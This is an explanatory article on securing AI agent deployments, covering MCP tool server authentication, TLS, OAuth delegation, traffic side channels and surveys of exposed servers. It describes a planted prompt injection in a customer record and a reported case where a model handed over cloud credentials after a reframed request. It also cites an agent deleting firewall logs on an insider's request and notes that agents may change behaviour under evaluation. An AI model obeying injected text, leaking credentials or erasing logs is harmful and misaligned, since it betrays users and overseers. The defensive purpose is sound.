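# Security checks for AI agent deployments: encrypted connections, tool server authentication, and whose credentials an agent uses

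## How an agent reaches its tools, and what a hygiene check tests

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses which tools to call, and with what inputs, to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a calendar or a payment service. A language model only produces text, so the program around it has to make each call over a connection, usually with a credential (a password, key or token that gives the caller access). Developers can build these connections badly however capable or well behaved the model is.

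Four weaknesses are common in AI agent deployments: traffic is unencrypted, tool servers (the programs that offer functions for agents to call) require no credential, one shared credential is used for many different users, and credentials are kept where the organisation that depends on them cannot see or revoke them. A hygiene check tests for faults of this kind. None of these is new to security engineers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends handling agents within existing security frameworks for roughly that reason, since agents run on the same hardware, software and networks as everything else. Following a single request from start to finish helps show where such faults can occur.

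### One request, from the question to the database

An invented company has 50 sales representatives and a database of 5,000 customer records. Each representative may see only the 100 records of their own customers, which is 2% of the database. The company's sales assistant is an agent that runs on an outside vendor's platform, and the vendor rents the language model from a separate provider. The agent reaches the database through a tool server that the company runs. During the day it answers representatives' questions, and every night it writes a summary across all accounts with no user present.

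A representative asks when a customer's contract runs out. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe an agent's work as a loop, and for the sales assistant the loop runs like this:

1. The representative's browser sends the question to the vendor's platform, where the agent runs.
2. The agent sends the question to the model provider, along with its standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
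3. The model returns text that names a tool and an input, here a customer number.
4. The agent calls the company's tool server with that name and input.
5. The tool server queries the database and returns the record to the agent.
6. The agent sends the record to the model provider as further context. The model either names another tool, which repeats the steps from 3 on, or writes the answer, which the agent passes to the representative.

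The connection to the model provider looks at first as if it carries only a question, but by step 6 it carries customer data too. The model, for its part, never connects to the tool server. The agent does, so the model has no need of the credential, and Kasselman and colleagues require that it have no access to one, because hostile text in its context could otherwise talk it into giving the credential away. (Their document is a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards, adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text and has since replaced it with a successor.)

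On the nightly run, a timer rather than a representative's request starts the agent in step 1. The later connections are the same, but the agent no longer makes them on a person's behalf.

### Hosts, clients, servers and the two transports

Steps 4 and 5 need a common format, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the specification, divides the work among three roles. The host is the application that contains the agent; it coordinates with the model, enforces security policy and handles user consent. Clients run inside the host, and each communicates with exactly one server. The server offers the tools. In the example, the vendor's platform is the host, and it creates one client for the company's tool server. If the assistant also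 read calendars through a calendar server, the host would create a second client. The full conversation is meant to stay with the host, so the calendar server should not see what passed between the agent and the customer database.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard ways to send messages, which mean the same thing however they are sent. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess and they exchange messages, one per line, over its standard input and output, so nothing listens on the network. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server is an independent process with a web address, many clients can connect to it, and each message is its own HTTP POST request.

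Whether a tool server runs as a subprocess or on the network decides most of what a tester has to worry about. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a subprocess stays within the host's own trust boundary, while a server on the network has all the security requirements of a conventional web application. The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't force anyone to meet those requirements. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes authorisation optional. Where developers support it, a subprocess should take its credentials from its environment (the settings a program receives when it starts), and a network server should follow a login scheme based on OAuth. The specification also only recommends authentication on network connections, using "SHOULD" rather than the stronger "MUST".

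Running a tool server locally does not remove every risk, though. If the vendor ran the tool server as a subprocess on its own platform, the agent could reach it without a network, but the subprocess would have to cross the internet to reach the company's database, and the vendor would now hold the database password. A tool server that runs on a laptop and uses HTTP has a different problem. A web page can send requests to it through DNS rebinding, a trick that makes a hostile website's name point at the visitor's own machine. The specification therefore requires servers to check which site a browser request came from, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

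The sales assistant runs on somebody else's platform and the tool server runs at the company, so they use HTTP. Without its routine fields, the request in step 4 looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_customer

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_customer",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "1042"}}}
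```

The model supplied the tool name and the customer number, and the client software supplied the `Authorization` line. In this request, only the token could identify the representative. A developer could add the representative's name as another argument, but the model would fill it in, and the tool server couldn't verify it. The full request can also include the client software's name and version, but the client reports these itself, without proof.

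The token must accompany every request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July revision removed both sessions and the opening handshake, so a server has no protocol-level session in which to store an earlier login. A tester can therefore meaningfully probe a server that follows the new revision by sending one request without a token.

### Encryption, authentication and authorisation

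Encryption stops others on the network from reading a message, and TLS, the usual protocol for it, also protects the message against alteration. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines what that requester may do. People often confuse the last two, partly because web servers report a missing or invalid credential with status code 401, officially labelled "Unauthorized". A caller with a valid credential but insufficient permissions gets a 403.

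Each of the three can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the company's tool server requires a valid token and returns only the records that the token's owner may see, but accepts plain HTTP. Anyone who can watch the traffic between vendor and company can read the records and copy the token. If it is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, they can then make their own requests. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), points out that the protocol itself cannot enforce or verify encryption, so inspecting the MCP messages would not reveal the fault. The tester has to examine the underlying connection.

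Zhou and colleagues found a tool server for customer records that its operator had meant for internal use but had mistakenly left without authentication. Anyone able to connect could query over 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, which is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510. Encryption would not have helped, because a stranger could still have queried the records over an encrypted connection.

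Authorisation can fail even when authentication and encryption work. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking. A sales assistant has the same fault if it can fetch all 5,000 records for a representative entitled to 100.

OAuth is the standard framework for granting one application limited access to another. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, often a person. The resource server holds the protected data. The client is the application that wants the data, and the authorization server issues it an access token after authenticating the owner and obtaining approval. In the paper's example, a financial management service wants a customer's bank transactions. The customer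 logs in with the bank and approves, and the service receives a token without seeing the password. The token can also have a scope, a list of permissions such as read-only access. MCP uses the same roles, with the MCP client as the OAuth client and the tool server as the resource server. The representative would be the resource owner, though the fit is slightly imperfect because the company owns the records and a representative can pass on only the access that the company allows. Hardt and colleagues also stress that OAuth is an authorization protocol and does not by itself authenticate users, so developers who need to know who the user is have to add something such as OpenID Connect.

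### The questions to ask at every hop

For each connection in the chain, a tester can ask the same things:

- Is it encrypted?
- Does the receiver authenticate the caller?
- Whose authority does the request carry?
- Who holds the credential?

Suppose the company set up the sales assistant the quick way, with one key that lets the vendor's platform into the tool server. The answers might then be:

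| Hop | Encrypted? | Caller authenticated? | Whose authority? | Who holds the credential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative to vendor's platform | Yes | Yes, by company login | The representative's | The representative's browser |
| Platform to model provider | Yes | Yes, by the vendor's key | The vendor's | The vendor |
| Platform to tool server | Yes | Yes, by one key for the whole assistant | The assistant's, covering all 5,000 records | The vendor |
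| Tool server to database | No, plain connection on the company's network | Yes, by password | The tool server's, covering all 5,000 records | The company |

Every hop works, and three of the four are encrypted. But the platform establishes the representative's identity in the first row, and by the third that identity is missing. The tool server receives the same key whichever of the 50 people is asking, so it cannot apply the limit of 100 records. The third row is much easier to defend for the nightly summary, because that job covers all accounts and doesn't act for any representative. The same credential can suit one of the assistant's jobs and be wrong for the other, so the authority question must be answered for each job as well as each hop.

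OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a similar list for access requests: who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify all this. A test of connections mostly cannot check purpose. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent renews a software subscription. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so every credential check passes, even though nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI also divides responsibility for custody, meaning who can read, use, replace and revoke a credential. A platform that stores credentials must protect them, while the customer must constrain and validate the access it grants. For the sales company, that division would matter in the third row of the table.

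### What makes a test a hygiene check

A hygiene check tests how a deployment is built. It has a stated pass condition, and its result does not depend on how the model behaves. For example, a defender with permission to test the company's tool server could request its list of tools without sending a credential. The server passes if it refuses with status 401. The NSA recommends regular scans for unauthenticated MCP servers as part of "baseline security hygiene", and this is the same test for one server. Another check calls the tool server directly, with whatever credential the platform uses when representative A is asking, and requests a record that only representative B may see. The deployment passes if the server refuses, and the quick version of the sales assistant fails this check.

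A test of whether an agent resists injected instructions produces a rate. For example, the tester writes an instruction into the notes field of a customer record, telling any assistant that reads it to email the customer list to an outside address. The tester then has the assistant summarise the record a hundred times and counts how often it obeys. The rate can change with the wording of the planted text or with a new version of the model, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour while under evaluation. By contrast, a server that rejects requests without a token gives the same result on every run until somebody changes the server or its configuration.

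That makes hygiene checks easier to run and interpret, but they test something narrower. If the planted instruction works on an assistant that carries only representative A's authority, the attacker can still get up to 100 records through the tool server, compared with 5,000 in the quick version.

Some failures are hard to classify as faults of behaviour or of construction. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent with broad write access that installs software patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The guidance lists this under behaviour risks. It is at least as much a fault of construction, because the agent's permissions allowed the deletion no matter who asked, and a tester could establish that without involving the model.

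By contrast, a deployment fails the check if it relies on a rule in the model's instructions. The vendor might tell the model to show representatives only their own customers, and the model might comply every time in a demonstration, but the direct request for representative B's record would still succeed. The same distinction applies to secrets in the model's context. Asking the model to reveal its key is a behaviour test, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model had a key to reveal. A hygiene check searches for the key in what the platform sends to the model provider.

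## Encrypted connections, and what encryption leaves open

TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts messages, protects them against alteration, and proves to the client that it has reached the right server. When the vendor's platform connects to `tools.example.com`, the tool server sends a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that the client already trusts. By signing it, the authority confirms that a particular public key belongs to that name. The client checks the name, the signature and the expiry date, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. Both ends derive a shared secret key and encrypt the rest of the conversation with it. The client normally sends the HTTP request, including the token, only after these checks succeed.

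### What plain HTTP gives away

Suppose the tool server's address in the platform's settings begins with `http://` instead. Anyone who can watch a network between the vendor and the company, such as an intruder on the company's own network, can do the following:

1. Read the request, which contains the tool name, the customer number and the bearer token, and then read the customer record in the reply.
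2. Copy the token into a new request and ask the server for its list of tools.
3. Call `get_customer` with other customer numbers. The server sees a valid token and answers.

In the quick version of the sales assistant, one token gives access to all 5,000 records until somebody replaces it. If each representative had their own token that expired after an hour, one captured token would expose at most 100 records. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived tokens to limit this kind of damage. But an observer who stays on the network can copy the next token, so expiry mostly helps with one-off leaks.

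TLS also stops attackers from altering traffic, which matters especially for agents because the reply to a tool call becomes part of the model's context. Without TLS, an attacker who can alter traffic can add an instruction to a customer record in transit, with no access to the database, or rewrite the tool descriptions.

### Mutual TLS still does not identify the user

In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate, so the tool server cannot identify the caller until it reads the token. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, so the tool server can verify that the caller is the vendor's platform and reject any other caller before an HTTP request arrives.

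Mutual TLS authenticates a piece of software, but as with the single key, the tool server still cannot identify which representative is making the request. It needs something verifiable about the user, such as a delegated user token, which can be sent over a mutual TLS connection. The nightly summary acts for no representative, so mutual TLS might be all the authentication it needs.

### The HTTPS rules and the loopback exception

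The Model Context Protocol's firm requirements for HTTPS concern OAuth. Authorization servers must use HTTPS at every endpoint, and every redirect URI must use either HTTPS or `localhost`. (A redirect URI is the address to which the browser returns after a login, carrying a one-time code that the client exchanges for a token.) Implementers must also follow OAuth 2.1's section on communication security. The protocol's description of Streamable HTTP uses an `https://` address as an example but does not require one. RFC 6750, an older standard for bearer tokens, requires clients to use TLS or an equivalent whenever they send one.

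However, Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of live remote tool servers relied on a fixed token or API key instead of OAuth. Such a server could receive its key over plain HTTP without breaking any OAuth rules. A hygiene check should therefore be stricter than the specification and require encryption on every hop that leaves a machine.

The exception for `localhost` exists because traffic to a loopback address (127.0.0.1, or ::1 in IPv6) never leaves the machine, so nobody on the network can watch it. Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises clients to reject `http://` for OAuth-related addresses in production and to allow it only for loopback addresses during development. An address such as `http://10.0.0.12` on a company's private network does not qualify. The guidance also tells developers to provide an explicit opt-out for testing. A tester should look for that setting, because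 it can easily be left on in production.

### Connections that look encrypted, or look unencrypted

A developer who connects to an internal server with a certificate issued in-house may get an error. The quickest fix is to turn off certificate checking, for instance with `verify=False` in Python. The address still begins with `https://`, and someone who only watches the traffic still can't read it, but the client now accepts any certificate. An attacker who can redirect the traffic can present their own certificate, decrypt the request, copy the token and pass the request on to the real server without being detected at either end. A deployment with certificate checking turned off therefore fails the check. The proper fix is to have the client trust the company's own certificate authority.

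TLS can also end before a request reaches the tool server. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the July 2026 revision, explained that a tool server can now run behind a plain load balancer, which spreads requests over several copies of the server and can route them by the `Mcp-Method` header. The balancer can read that header only after decrypting the request, so the client's TLS connection ends there. The balancer may then open a second TLS connection to the tool server or forward the request over plain HTTP, and the two look identical from outside. Plain HTTP is fine if both programs run on one machine and communicate over loopback. If the request crosses a network, even inside one data centre, an intruder on that network can do everything in the list above, and gets every client's traffic in one place.

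The balancer can read all the content in any case. MCP lets a server mark tool inputs to be copied into headers, so that intermediaries can use them without parsing the message. If the company marked the customer number and the balancer logged the headers, customer numbers would accumulate in a log file that TLS does not protect.

Conversely, a service mesh can make encrypted traffic look unencrypted. It places a small proxy beside each program, and the proxies encrypt traffic between machines, usually with mutual TLS. The program sends plain HTTP to its own proxy over loopback, so its configuration might contain `http://tool-server:8080` even though everything on the network is encrypted. But some meshes have a permissive mode, meant for gradual migration, in which the proxies also accept plain connections. The program's configuration looks the same whether or not this mode is on, so a tester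 has to send a plain request from a machine outside the mesh and see whether the proxy refuses it.

### Local servers that are not so local

Suppose a representative's laptop runs a tool server on port 8000 that accepts connections only from the laptop itself and asks for no credential. DNS rebinding lets a web page reach it in these steps:

1. The representative visits `http://attacker.example:8000`, and a script on the page starts to run.
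2. The attacker changes the DNS record for `attacker.example` to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script sends a request to `attacker.example:8000`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the tool server on the laptop.
4. Browsers decide what a script may read by comparing names and ports, and these still match. The script gets the reply, unless the browser blocks public pages from reaching local addresses, as some now do.

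The browser's request carries an `Origin` header containing `attacker.example`. The specification requires servers to check this header and answer with status 403 if it is invalid. TLS would also have stopped the attack, because a certificate for `localhost` doesn't match `attacker.example`, so the browser would have refused to connect. The loopback exception is therefore safe against eavesdroppers, but it gives up the server identity check that would stop rebinding. Local development tools have serious flaws in practice. The NSA cites one in MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers, that let crafted messages run code until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

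A more common mistake is to start a local server on 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface, instead of 127.0.0.1. Anyone on the same café Wi-Fi can then connect to it, and the loopback exception no longer applies because requests cross a network in plain text. The `Origin` check doesn't help much, because an attacker who isn't using a browser can omit or forge the header. The listening address is a less reliable test for a server inside a container, which often has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to be reachable at all. Whether outsiders can reach that server depends on how the host publishes the port.

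For servers that only local programs need, the safer options in the MCP guidance are the stdio transport, a required token, or a Unix domain socket (a connection point in the file system that file permissions can protect).

### Tokens that only their owner can use

TLS protects a token only while it travels, but attackers can also find tokens in a client's storage or a server's logs. To guard against this, a sender-constrained token works only with a private key that the client keeps and never sends.

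DPoP, defined in RFC 9449, does this inside the HTTP request. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the client sends a short proof, signed with the private key, that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The tool server checks that the key used to sign the proof matches the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot sign a valid proof without the private key.

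The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, though, which matters more for MCP than for many web services. An ordinary web service might have one address for reading customer records and another for deleting them. In MCP, every call is a POST to the same address, and the body contains the tool's name and inputs. An attacker who captured a token and a fresh proof could attach both to a different tool call. The server would accept that call until the proof became too old, unless it recorded each proof's identifier and refused repeats, so DPoP doesn't replace TLS. The NSA suggests adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to the MCP messages themselves. That would close the gap, but it is an extension that both the client and the server would have to implement.

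RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS instead. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token, and the tool server compares it with the certificate on the connection. This needs no separate proof for each request, but it is harder to use with load balancers. If TLS ends at a balancer, the balancer has to pass the client's certificate to the tool server in a header. The tool server must accept that header only from the balancer, because otherwise anyone could forge it.

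Neither method changes what a token allows. Even if the sales assistant's single key were sender-constrained, whoever controlled the vendor's platform could still use it to access all 5,000 records.

### What size and timing reveal

Even a correct TLS connection shows an observer which addresses are communicating, when, and how much they send. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for modern TLS as

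$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

where $C$ is a constant. Language models generate text in small pieces, each a word or part of one, and many services stream the pieces as they appear. An observer who cannot read any of them still sees a sequence of sizes and pauses.

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether that sequence reveals the topic of a question. They had a language model generate 100 variants of a question about the legality of money laundering, sent each variant 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on variants left out of training. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when a classifier finds every target without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, between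 82% and 84% for Google's models, and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's.

The most alarming result is a projection that, for 17 models, the classifiers would still catch 5 to 20% of target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. This projection rests on less data than it seems to. For four of the models, projected precision falls to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among roughly 2,340 unrelated questions (a fifth of the 11,716) would produce that figure. So "100% precision" probably means no false alarms in a test of about that size, and one or two would have changed the result completely. McDonald and Bar Or also urge a conservative reading of these projections. The leak is real, but the experiment does not establish how well mass surveillance would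 work.

They began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes by October, while others declined or did not reply. The main fix, described in Microsoft (2025), is a field called "obfuscation" that adds text of random length to each streamed piece. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, a seemingly small drop. Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk no longer practical, which is plausible for rare topics, where even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true hits. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

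Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results in *NetEcho*. They examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. They used a language model to reconstruct whole conversations from the encrypted traffic of medical and legal applications, and report recovering about 70% of the information on average. The attacker needs access to the same application, as a colleague would have, to collect sample conversations and the matching traffic in advance.

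Agents reveal more than chatbots do to someone observing their encrypted traffic, because each tool call adds its own burst of traffic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding or contract analysis. From encrypted traffic alone, their classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from just one agent in the team, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the classifier only had to choose among ten known kinds of task, and all the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server. When the researchers trained the classifier on one form of team organisation and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from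 83% to 52%.

The sites an agent visits can sometimes reveal what its user asked, even when the connections are encrypted. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 domains while researching a question on the web. They recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts using only the addresses and timing of the visits. Padding the model's replies would not prevent this leak, because the information comes from the agent's web visits.

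Complete protection would mean sending data at a constant rate, which more than doubles the bandwidth, according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026). A less demanding measure is to turn off streaming where nobody is waiting to read the reply. Nobody reads the sales assistant's nightly summary until morning, for example, so nothing is lost if it receives each reply whole. Most companies should deal with plain HTTP before any of this, because it exposes the records themselves.

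### How common is plain HTTP?

There is no sound figure for the share of public tool servers that use HTTPS, because the two large scans of these servers measured other things. Zhou and colleagues concentrated on authentication and assumed that TLS channels were intact. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them for vulnerabilities, assuming an attacker who does not intercept traffic. Padilla also found servers partly through public logs of issued certificates, which would bias any count towards servers with HTTPS.

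Even a better scan of the internet would miss many unencrypted connections, because those between a load balancer and a tool server, or between a tool server and its database, can't be seen from outside. A company can count them only from inside its own network.

### The plaintext check

The check starts with a search of configuration and code:

```sh
grep -rnE '(http|ws)://' config/ src/
grep -rnE 'verify *= *False|CERT_NONE|rejectUnauthorized|NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED|InsecureSkipVerify|sslmode' config/ src/
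```

The first line finds unencrypted web addresses and `ws://`, the unencrypted form of the WebSocket protocol. The second finds common ways of switching off certificate checks in Python, Node.js and Go, plus the TLS setting of PostgreSQL databases, whose addresses contain neither `http` nor `ws`. (On its own agent platform, Microsoft supplies a ready-made query for requests to non-HTTPS addresses.) Some hits will be harmless, such as loopback addresses or programs inside a mesh, and settings may also sit in environment variables or a vendor's console, where this search doesn't reach. So the tester then tries each hop, with permission and a dummy token:

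1. Send a request to the `http://` version of the server's address. The server passes if it refuses the connection or returns an error. A redirect to HTTPS is not enough if any client still has the old address, because that client sends its token in plain text before it learns of the redirect.
2. Point a test copy of the client at a server with an untrusted certificate, and then at one whose certificate is valid for a different name. The client passes if it breaks off both times before sending the token.
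3. Behind every proxy, record the network traffic while sending a request that contains a made-up customer number, and search the recording for it. The hop fails if the number appears anywhere except on loopback. Compression can hide the number, so the tester should also confirm that the connection opened with a TLS handshake.
4. On machines with local tool servers, list the listening ports and send each server a request with a foreign `Origin` header. A server passes if it listens only on loopback and answers 403.

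The company cannot record traffic between the vendor's platform and the model provider, so it has to ask the vendor for evidence. Until the evidence arrives, the result is "untested" rather than "pass".

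## Tool servers that ask for no credential

An unauthenticated tool server carries out requests without a token, key, client certificate or any other proof of who is making them. It answers anyone who connects, even if it uses TLS correctly on every connection.

How much this matters depends on how far a stranger gets. Suppose the sales company forgets to switch on the token check in its tool server:

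1. A stranger asks for the list of tools and learns that `get_customer` exists, what it does and what input it takes. This is open listing.
2. The stranger calls `get_customer` with the number 1042, and the server runs the function. This is open calling.
3. To run it, the server logs in to the database with its own stored password, which covers all 5,000 records, and sends back the customer's record. This is open data.

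The stranger never needs the database password, because the server uses it for whoever calls.

A tool server may list its tools to anyone, let anyone call them, or expose a sensitive backend, and it can have one of these faults without the others. Some servers show their tools to everyone but refuse calls without a token, and a weather server may accept calls from anyone but hold nothing private. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a survey by the cloud security company Wiz, measured all three faults. Among organisations' MCP servers reachable from the internet, about 70% gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive backend. Wiz doesn't give the number of servers behind these percentages. The 42% is probably an undercount, because the researchers didn't call tools that write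 or delete. Since the three figures differ so much, a headline about "unauthenticated MCP servers" is hard to interpret without knowing which fault was counted.

### Why an open server breaks no rule

The Model Context Protocol makes authorisation optional, even in its July 2026 revision. Its strict rules on tokens, such as the requirement to reject tokens issued for another service, apply only to servers that support authorisation. A server that doesn't support it still conforms to the specification.

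Asking for no credential is reasonable for a tool server that runs as a subprocess, because the operating system already controls which programs can talk to it. It becomes a problem when a developer puts the same server on a network. Padilla blames the defaults, because the development kits don't turn on authentication for network servers and popular hosting platforms give a new server a public address without requiring a login. Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data stores, once shipped with similarly open network ports, and their users had to repair the damage afterwards. Padilla proposes reversing the default, so that a developer who wants an open server has to configure one explicitly. That seems like little extra work, and an auditor could search for the setting.

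Wiz also points to age. Nearly all the servers in its survey negotiated the original protocol version from November 2024, which had no authentication mechanism. But *MCP Servers on the Internet*, from the scanning company Censys, found that 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 version, which added OAuth, and only 8.3% reported the original. In the old handshake, the client proposes a version and the server normally accepts it if it supports it, so each figure may mostly reflect what the scanner proposed. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Censys was able to list the tools of thousands of servers without presenting a credential, even though those servers supported the version with OAuth.

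### What the scans counted

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for traces of MCP such as its header names, and found 28,715 distinct combinations of address and port. Their script sent each one `initialize`, the message that opened an MCP connection before the July 2026 revision, and 7,973 returned a valid MCP reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

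A few things could push the 40.55% up or down:

- Some of the 20,742 discarded candidates may be MCP servers that refuse strangers before sending anything recognisable. If so, the true share without authentication is lower.
- A server can advertise OAuth and not enforce it. When Zhou and colleagues picked out 1,118 OAuth servers for later tests, 32 of them turned out to require no authentication. This pushes the share up, though only slightly.
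- The scan counted addresses rather than operators. Among the same 1,118 servers, 387 were redundant, for instance several copies of one deployment. One careless operator with many copies could therefore weigh as much as dozens of careful ones.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of audited servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth, but the scan had already excluded most servers that properly enforce it. The candidates came from eleven sources, including certificate logs, software registries and directories of MCP servers. The scanner sent each candidate an `initialize` request without a credential and required a successful reply with status 200. A server that follows MCP's OAuth rules typically answers a request without a token with 401, and Padilla set aside servers that returned authentication errors. The 34 OAuth servers that remained presumably answer `initialize` first and ask for a token later. One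 would expect a figure of around 90% from such a pool even if OAuth were common on the internet.

A server without OAuth may still ask for another credential, such as an API key. In the third of four scanning runs, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) allowed tool calls without any credential. The paper's discussion section nevertheless calls the 91.8% a rate of "unauthenticated servers", and readers will probably repeat that. The 22.8% may be slightly too low, because Padilla found that many fixed tokens were predictable or even empty, and a server that accepts an empty token is open in practice.

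Censys counted 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses as of 28 April 2026, four days after it began collecting. By 6 May it had counted over 21,000 services. Most of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed, since the number of servers is unlikely to have grown by two thirds in eight days. Censys listed each server's tools and other resources without a credential and called none of them. Every service in the count had answered an anonymous handshake, so we can't use the count to estimate what share of servers require authentication.

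An earlier scan by the security company Knostic has the same limitation. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg, 2025) reported 1,862 servers found through Shodan. The team checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without asking for a credential. Because the team had searched for servers that answered an anonymous handshake, this result doesn't show how common authentication was in 2025.

| Scan | Servers counted | Servers likely to be missing | Result |
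|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, 2025 | 119 checked, of 1,862 found | Those that refuse an anonymous handshake | 100% open listing |
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 | Those that refuse an anonymous handshake | No meaningful share |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | Those that send strangers no valid MCP reply | 40.55% without authentication |
| Padilla, July 2026, audit | 414 | Those that return authentication errors | 91.8% without OAuth |
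| Padilla, July 2026, third run | 464 | Those that return authentication errors | 22.8% open calling |
| Wiz | Not given | Unknown | 70% open listing, 42% returning data, 10% sensitive backend |

The figures that come closest to measuring how many servers let anyone call their tools without a credential are 22.8%, 40.55% and 42%. Based on these, roughly a fifth to two fifths of the public MCP servers that scanners can recognise are open in this way. The share among all public servers is probably lower, because scanners have trouble recognising well-protected ones. None of these figures covers servers on internal networks.

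### Mostly demonstrations, with a customer database among them

Zhou and colleagues opened a random selection of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed a customer database of over 5,000 records, which led to CVE-2025-61510. They don't report how many servers they opened, so we can't estimate from this case how often open servers expose sensitive data.

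Wiz's 10% is the closest available figure to a rate of sensitive backends. If it held for all 7,973 servers in the scan by Zhou and colleagues, about 800 would have one. That is likely too high, because Wiz studied organisations' cloud environments, which probably contain fewer hobby projects than the internet at large. But Wiz's examples are serious. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance without a login. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker that held security cases and hardcoded passwords. A third let strangers run their own queries on every database connected to a business reporting system. In the same survey, MCP appeared in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those exposed at least one server, so roughly 13% of all environments had a server that needed checking.

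Lists of tool names are poor evidence of whether a server is dangerous or safe. Censys found roughly 90 servers offering tools with names such as `run_command`, and Padilla counted 687 tools for running shell commands across 640 servers. If such a tool works, a stranger can take over the machine, but a developer can also publish a tool called `shell_exec` that does nothing. The most alarming server in the Censys data was named `prod-corp-mcp-server` and displayed what looked like API keys on 18 hosts. The researchers concluded that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers.

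In some deployments the tool is a language model with access to a shell, so a stranger's input becomes a prompt. Wiz tested one in which the model's judgement was the only control. The model refused a direct request for cloud credentials, but returned them when the researchers described the same action as a routine check of the machine's role.

A company is unlikely to notice from its logs that strangers are using an open server. The server makes the same database query with the same stored password no matter who asks, so there are no failed logins to trigger an alarm. Wiz therefore recommends requiring authentication or limiting the stored credential so that it can't reach anything sensitive.

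### Langflow: a login system that let everyone in

A server with a complete login system can still let visitors in without a credential. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and workflows, can offer those workflows to other agents as MCP tools. Its automatic login setting signs visitors in as superusers (administrators with full rights) without asking for a password. Langflow's code describes the setting as suitable only for development, but it was on by default in version 1.12.8.

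IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a similar earlier flaw, CVE-2026-9103, in which Langflow's automatic login address gave anyone who could reach it a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow's permissive rules for requests from other websites also meant that a malicious web page might be able to steal such a token. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that later fixes shortened the token's lifetime but still gave a session to anyone who asked. A shorter lifetime limits the damage from a leaked token, but it does almost nothing when a stranger can request a new one at any time.

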